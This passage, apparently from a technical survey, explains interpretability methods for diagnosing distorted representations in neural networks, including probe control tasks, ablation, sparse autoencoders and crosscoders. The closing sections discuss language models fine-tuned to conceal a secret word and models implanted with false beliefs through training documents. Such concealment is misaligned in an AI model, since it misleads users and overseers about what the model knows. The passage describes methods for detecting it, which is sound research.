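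The largest case so far comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The paper introduces a way to find directions in a model's activity by their effect on its words. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in activity affects the final layer at the same and later positions in a text, then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gave every word or word piece in the vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to produce it. Combinations of a few of these directions form what the researchers call the J-space.

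When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude could still speak fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with complex reasoning. According to a summary by the company Apolo, the J-space accounts for only a few per cent of the variance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites these interventions as a case where the component with less variance had the larger effect on the task, but cautions against generalizing beyond the conditions tested.

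Unlike the experiment with easy and hard features, this one didn't give the two parts of the activity equal roles. The researchers also selected the J-space for its effect on words, so it was likely to have some effect on behaviour. The rest of the activity is still useful, since Anthropic reports that grammar and the recall of simple facts don't depend on the J-space. The importance of a weak component therefore depends on which behaviour researchers test, and a test of fluent speech alone would have made the J-space look almost irrelevant.

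## How to test a model for distortion

The cases so far suggest a six-step procedure for diagnosing distortion. Each step detects something the others miss, so no single measurement is enough.

### Six steps

The researcher first lists the variables the network should represent and defines a distance between the values of each. For a taxi network, the variables might be the current intersection and the destination, with distances measured in blocks. It helps to list several forms of the same variable, since linear probes recovered almost the whole Othello board once researchers labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

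Next, the researcher trains the same kind of network on the same inputs with at least two objectives, and repeats each run from different starting weights. Three runs per objective are often too few. If two objectives make no difference and every run has a 45 per cent chance of learning a variable, the rate in Vakalis's 20 identical runs, two groups of three runs will still differ by two or more successes 22 per cent of the time. With ten runs per objective, a gap at least that large in the success rate would arise less than 1 per cent of the time. The researcher can also train a group of networks on shuffled targets, which keep everything about the objective except its content.

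The other four steps examine the trained networks. First, the researcher uses a probe to decode each variable in one region of the environment at a time. Second, the researcher measures the spacing of states in the network's representation, using either the distances between states or the magnification factor at each state. Third, the researcher intervenes on the representation to find which differences between states affect the output. A probe may be able to decode several descriptions of the environment, and decoding can't show which one the network relies on. The last step is therefore to retrain the network on small new tasks, as in the inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues.

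| Step | Omission | Merging | Rescaling | What can give a false result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State variables and distances | Defines it | Defines it | Defines it | A variable in a form the network doesn't use; distance in pixels when metres matter |
| 2. Compare objectives | Tests its cause | Tests its cause | Tests its cause | Different coverage or capacity; too few runs |
| 3. Decode each variable | Suggests it, if several kinds of probe fail | Yes, if scored region by region | No | A probe that memorizes; a probe that is too simple; a correlated variable |
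| 4. Measure geometry | Suggests it, if changing only that variable moves nothing | Yes | Yes | Ignoring noise; stretching that later weights undo |
| 5. Intervene | No | Shows which differences the output ignores | No | A second copy elsewhere; activity unlike any in training |
| 6. Retrain on new tasks | Suggests it, if the task stays hard to learn | Shows which states the network treats alike | Suggests it, if new tasks rely less on weak features | Too much or too little retraining; random labels that penalize sensible generalization |

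Omission is the hardest verdict to establish, because it means that no decoder could recover the variable. The best evidence is a positive control, which shows that the probe can find the variable when the network keeps it. In Vakalis's case, an extra output made the hidden coefficient readable.

### Safeguards for probes

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by first training probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activity of the language model ELMo. It then trains probes on a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it appears. "Dog" might always be tagged as a preposition, for example. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy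 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

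Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorize.

Barez and colleagues still recommend control tasks in their 2026 overview, and treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of the methods compared, although other evidence suggested the opposite. Random tags depend on the word, and the representation contains the word's identity, so a high control score may reflect what the representation contains as well as what the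 probe can memorize.

A better control targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers retrained the probes with labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Similarly, for the maps in Llama-2, shuffling coordinates among towns in the same country would show how much of a probe's score comes from identifying only the country.

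For continuous variables, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares the probe's error with its error on shuffled targets:

$$\text{error reduction}=1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

On the road from 0 to 10, a probe trained on shuffled positions can do no better than guessing the middle, for an average error of 2.5. A probe on the network that stores only the side of the junction can reduce the average error to 1.25. The error reduction is therefore 0.5, lower than the network's $R^2$ of 0.75.

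### How much effort the decoding takes

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort as the number of bits an imagined sender needs to send the labels to a receiver, including the bits needed to convey the probe. The sender and receiver both have the network's activity for every input, but only the sender has the labels.

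In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. With $K$ possible labels and block boundaries $t_1<\dots<t_S=n$, the total is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $x$ is the activity, $y$ the labels and $p_{\theta_i}$ the probe after $i$ blocks. Take 10,000 yes-or-no labels and two probes that both end at 98 per cent accuracy. A label costs 1 bit before the probe has learned anything and about 0.14 bits afterwards. If one probe learns after 100 examples and the other after 5,000, the totals are about 1,500 and 5,700 bits.

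In one of ELMo's layers, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7 per cent). Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. The online code took 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones, and the shorter code correctly indicates that the layer encodes the real tags better.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a baseline that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights above them. The effect of training was clearer in code length than in accuracy. Part-of-speech probes on the first layer scored 97.8 per cent with the trained weights and 95.7 per cent with the random ones, while the code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. Without such a baseline, a researcher could credit the training objective with structure that was already in the input or that any network of that design would produce.

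Description length grows with the number of labels, so it suits comparisons on the same dataset. Another measure is usable information, the V-information from the previous section. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) shows that it equals ordinary mutual information when decoders have no limits and becomes $R^2$ under suitable limits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which counts only what the representation adds to another variable, such as what it adds about a town's position when the country is already known. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that the version for single inputs can be negative, which means that the decoder would have done better without the representation. Averaging these values over each region would help locate merging that a good overall score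 hides.

### Removing or replacing a feature

To test whether behaviour depends on a feature, a researcher can remove it from the activity or replace it with a different value. Suppose a feature lies along one direction $u$ of length 1. If $h$ is the activity for an input, $\mu$ the average activity and $h^*$ the activity for an input with a different value of the feature, the two operations are

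$$h_{\text{removed}}=h-\big(u^\top(h-\mu)\big)u,\qquad h_{\text{replaced}}=h+\big(u^\top(h^*-h)\big)u.$$

Removing the feature gives every input the same value along $u$. In the four-number layer from the previous section, it would change $3e$, which is always −3 or 3, to 0. The easy output would then be 0, which is neither of its two answers. A larger network might respond unpredictably to such unfamiliar activity, and the researcher could mistake this damage for evidence that the network depends on the feature. Replacement avoids the problem here because it changes 3 to −3, which switches the output to the other answer.

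Each test needs a control in which the researcher changes the activity by the same amount in an unrelated direction. If behaviour changes just as much, the test provides little evidence about the feature. Vakalis includes a control of this kind when removing sources of information, checks that the altered activity still resembles normal activity, and accepts instrument failure as a possible conclusion.

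To rule out a second copy of the feature, the researcher should train a new probe on the activations that remain after removing one direction, remove any direction it finds, and repeat until a new probe does no better than chance. Each removal also takes away more of the other features, so the control must remove the same number of unrelated directions.

### A diagnosis with numbers

Suppose a cleaning robot trained on reward has to choose between two rooms, and the door to the second room is open half the time. A linear probe predicts whether the door is open from a layer of 100 numbers with 98 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe scores 55 per cent on a control task that gives each place on the floor a random label, and 64 per cent on an untrained network. The door's state accounts for 3 per cent of the layer's variance. Replacing the layer's representation of the door's state changes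 the robot's choice in 90 per cent of trials, while changes of the same size in random directions do so in 4 per cent.

The network represents the door and uses it, so there is neither omission nor merging. The door's low variance is compatible with 98 per cent accuracy. If the noise along the door's direction follows a bell curve, that accuracy requires only that the noise account for less than about 0.7 per cent of the total variance. If, for example, the reference description gives the door and the robot's position equal weight, but position accounts for 40 per cent of the variance, the representation has rescaled the door. We can't tell from these numbers whether the reward caused the rescaling.

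If everything else stays the same, the door is still present and the model still uses it whether the variance is 30 per cent or 0.3 per cent. The variance affects only the amount of rescaling and the risk that a variance-based method will miss the door.

If the probe's accuracy drops to 75 per cent, that average may hide differences between distances. The probe might score 98 per cent when the robot is near the door and 52 per cent when it is far away, which would mean that the network merges the open and closed states at a distance. A score of 75 per cent at every distance would suggest that the representation is noisy or that a linear probe reads it badly. A more flexible probe could help to tell these two apart.

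Suppose instead that replacing the door's state changes only 4 per cent of choices, no more than a random change does. The robot may carry the information without using it, or it may use a second copy. It may also use the information for a decision that the trials didn't include, such as when to return to its charger.

The baselines can also change the conclusion. If the probe scored 96 per cent on the control task, its 98 per cent would be weak evidence that the network represents the door clearly. If it scored 97 per cent on the untrained network, training on reward would not explain why the door is readable. In both cases, the successful intervention would still show that the direction the probe found affects the robot's choices.

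To find out what caused the rescaling, the researcher trains the same network to reconstruct its camera images, using the same recorded images for both objectives. Suppose the door's share rises from 3 per cent with reward to 12 per cent with reconstruction. If repeated runs give 2 to 4 per cent with reward and 10 to 14 per cent with reconstruction, the rescaling is purpose-driven. If both sets of runs range from 2 to 14 per cent, the difference could be chance.

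### Large language models before and after fine-tuning

For a large language model, nobody has a complete description of the true state behind its text, and retraining it with another objective usually costs too much. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning is a partial substitute, because the two versions have the same design and a shared training history. But fine-tuning usually changes the data as well as the objective, so the comparison shows the effect of both together.

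The simplest method subtracts one model's activity from the other's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) fed 10,000 ordinary texts to both models and averaged the difference in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. The paper then inserted this average difference into a prompt to see which words it made the model predict, and also added it to the model's activity while the model wrote. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks" and "investments", even though the texts were unrelated to finance.

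The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models. A GPT-5 agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. They suspect the trace is a form of overfitting to training examples that all share a topic. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed it, so the method's success on narrowly trained models may not carry over to ordinary chat training.

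This method is also a poor detector of distortion as defined here. Adding the same difference to every representation leaves the distances between them unchanged, so an average difference can show what the fine-tuning was about but miss any stretching or merging. To find those changes, a researcher would have to compare the distances between the same pairs of inputs in both models.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

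The sparse autoencoders from the previous section search for features without a list of variables. If $x$ is a model's activity, $d_j$ are the learned directions and $z_j$ are their weights, most of them zero, training in the standard version minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j,\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_j z_j d_j,\qquad z_j\ge 0,$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using features. The hope is that each direction will match one feature of the model. The dictionary usually contains many more directions than the activity has numbers, because models may store more features than they have dimensions.

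This objective also causes distortions. A feature of strength $a$, whose direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with any other, contributes $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ to the loss. This is lowest at $z=a-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=1$, a feature of strength 3 shrinks to 2.5 and one of strength 0.4 disappears, even if the model's behaviour depends heavily on it.

Newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. Training then favors the features that reduce average error the most. A feature of strength 1 reduces error by an average of 0.1 if it is active in one input in ten, and by 0.001 if it is active in one input in a thousand.

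*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial activity made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Even when all features were equally common, one design explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while another recovered nearly all of them.

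One experiment on a real language model compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which some parts were fixed at random values or restricted to stay near them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well people or models could interpret their features, and the ordinary ones scored 0.90. For editing the model's behaviour, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Such scores alone therefore don't prove that an autoencoder has found real features. The result doesn't prove that the ordinary versions learned nothing, because one of the restricted versions could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees from its random start.

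Better sparse autoencoder designs will be hard to recognize without better tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six common tests and found that two should not be used. At some settings, both gave lower scores the longer a sparse autoencoder trained. Only 7 of 34 measures could reliably show differences between four similar designs beyond chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different design scored best in each of three training runs. The most reliable test of features used probes on 113 datasets.

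### Crosscoders

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models. Both share the same weights $f_j$ for a given text, but each has its own directions:

$$\hat x_{\text{base}}=b_{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat x_{\text{chat}}=b_{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If a feature's direction has near-zero length in the base model but not in the chat model, the feature appears to be new.

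In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that many such features weren't new. With the same penalty as above and $\lambda=1$, a feature with strength 0.4 in the base model and 3 in the chat model would get values of 0 and 2.5. Chat training only strengthened the feature, but the crosscoder shows it as absent from the base model, so rescaling looks like omission. A feature can also seem new because the crosscoder represents it with a different combination of directions in the base model.

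Minder and colleagues checked each apparently new feature by measuring how well its chat direction explained the base model's activity. Most features failed this check in the original crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, but most passed in a version that limits the number of active features instead of penalizing them.

They then tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activity and passing the result through the later layers of the chat model. Adding all the crosscoder's features closed 59 per cent of the gap from the chat model's predictions over whole responses, and 78 per cent near the start. But over whole responses, the activity that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did, so studying only the features would miss much of what chat training changed. The method also can't distinguish a newly learned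 feature from an old one that has become active in different contexts.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of weak changes. The method reserves most of the dictionary for features that the two models don't share and adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the models' activities. Across 10 narrowly fine-tuned models, it found features that changed the relevant behaviour when added or subtracted. Earlier crosscoders did worse, but the much simpler subtraction method did about as well. Because the fine-tuning was narrow here too, the same doubt about realism applies.

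Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Such a comparison can suggest features to test, but it can't show that the objective caused a difference, because the models differ in data and design as well as training.

### A distorted map or a false answer

All these methods examine internal activity, while most users see only a model's answers. A wrong answer can come from a distorted representation or from an accurate one that the answer doesn't reflect. Suppose a language model answers that Lille is south of Paris. If its representation is wrong, a probe trained on other towns should also place Lille south of Paris, and the model's directions from Paris to Lille should lead the wrong way. If the representation is accurate, the probe and the directions should both be right.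 The probe has to be trained on towns where nothing should make the model's answers differ from its representation, or it may learn to predict the answers.

A recent experiment deliberately creates the second situation. Researchers trained language models to play a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but must not say it. The model has to represent the word to give good hints, so a missing or distorted representation can't explain why it doesn't say the word. Six of the 33 models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* were trained this way, with the secret words "smile", "leaf" and "gold". According to the paper, earlier work had already shown that interpretability methods can recover what such models conceal.

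The same collection included 20 models trained on documents that presented false facts, for example about baking cakes. The right diagnosis is less obvious for these models, because training may have changed how they represent the facts or taught them to talk as if the false claims were true. The subtraction method can't distinguish between these possibilities, since it mainly reveals the topic of the training.

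*Believe It or Not* (2025) tests this by labeling the training documents with notices that their content is false. The notices reduced the model's agreement with the most blatantly false claims, but not with more plausible ones. The researchers suggest that the notices may lead the model to learn some of the content as something like role-play, separate from what it treats as true. The plausible claims behave more like changed beliefs, but this evidence comes only from the model's answers. A more direct test would use a probe trained to separate true from false statements on unrelated subjects. If the probe classified an implanted claim as false while the model asserted it, the model's internal representation would be accurate even though its answer was not.
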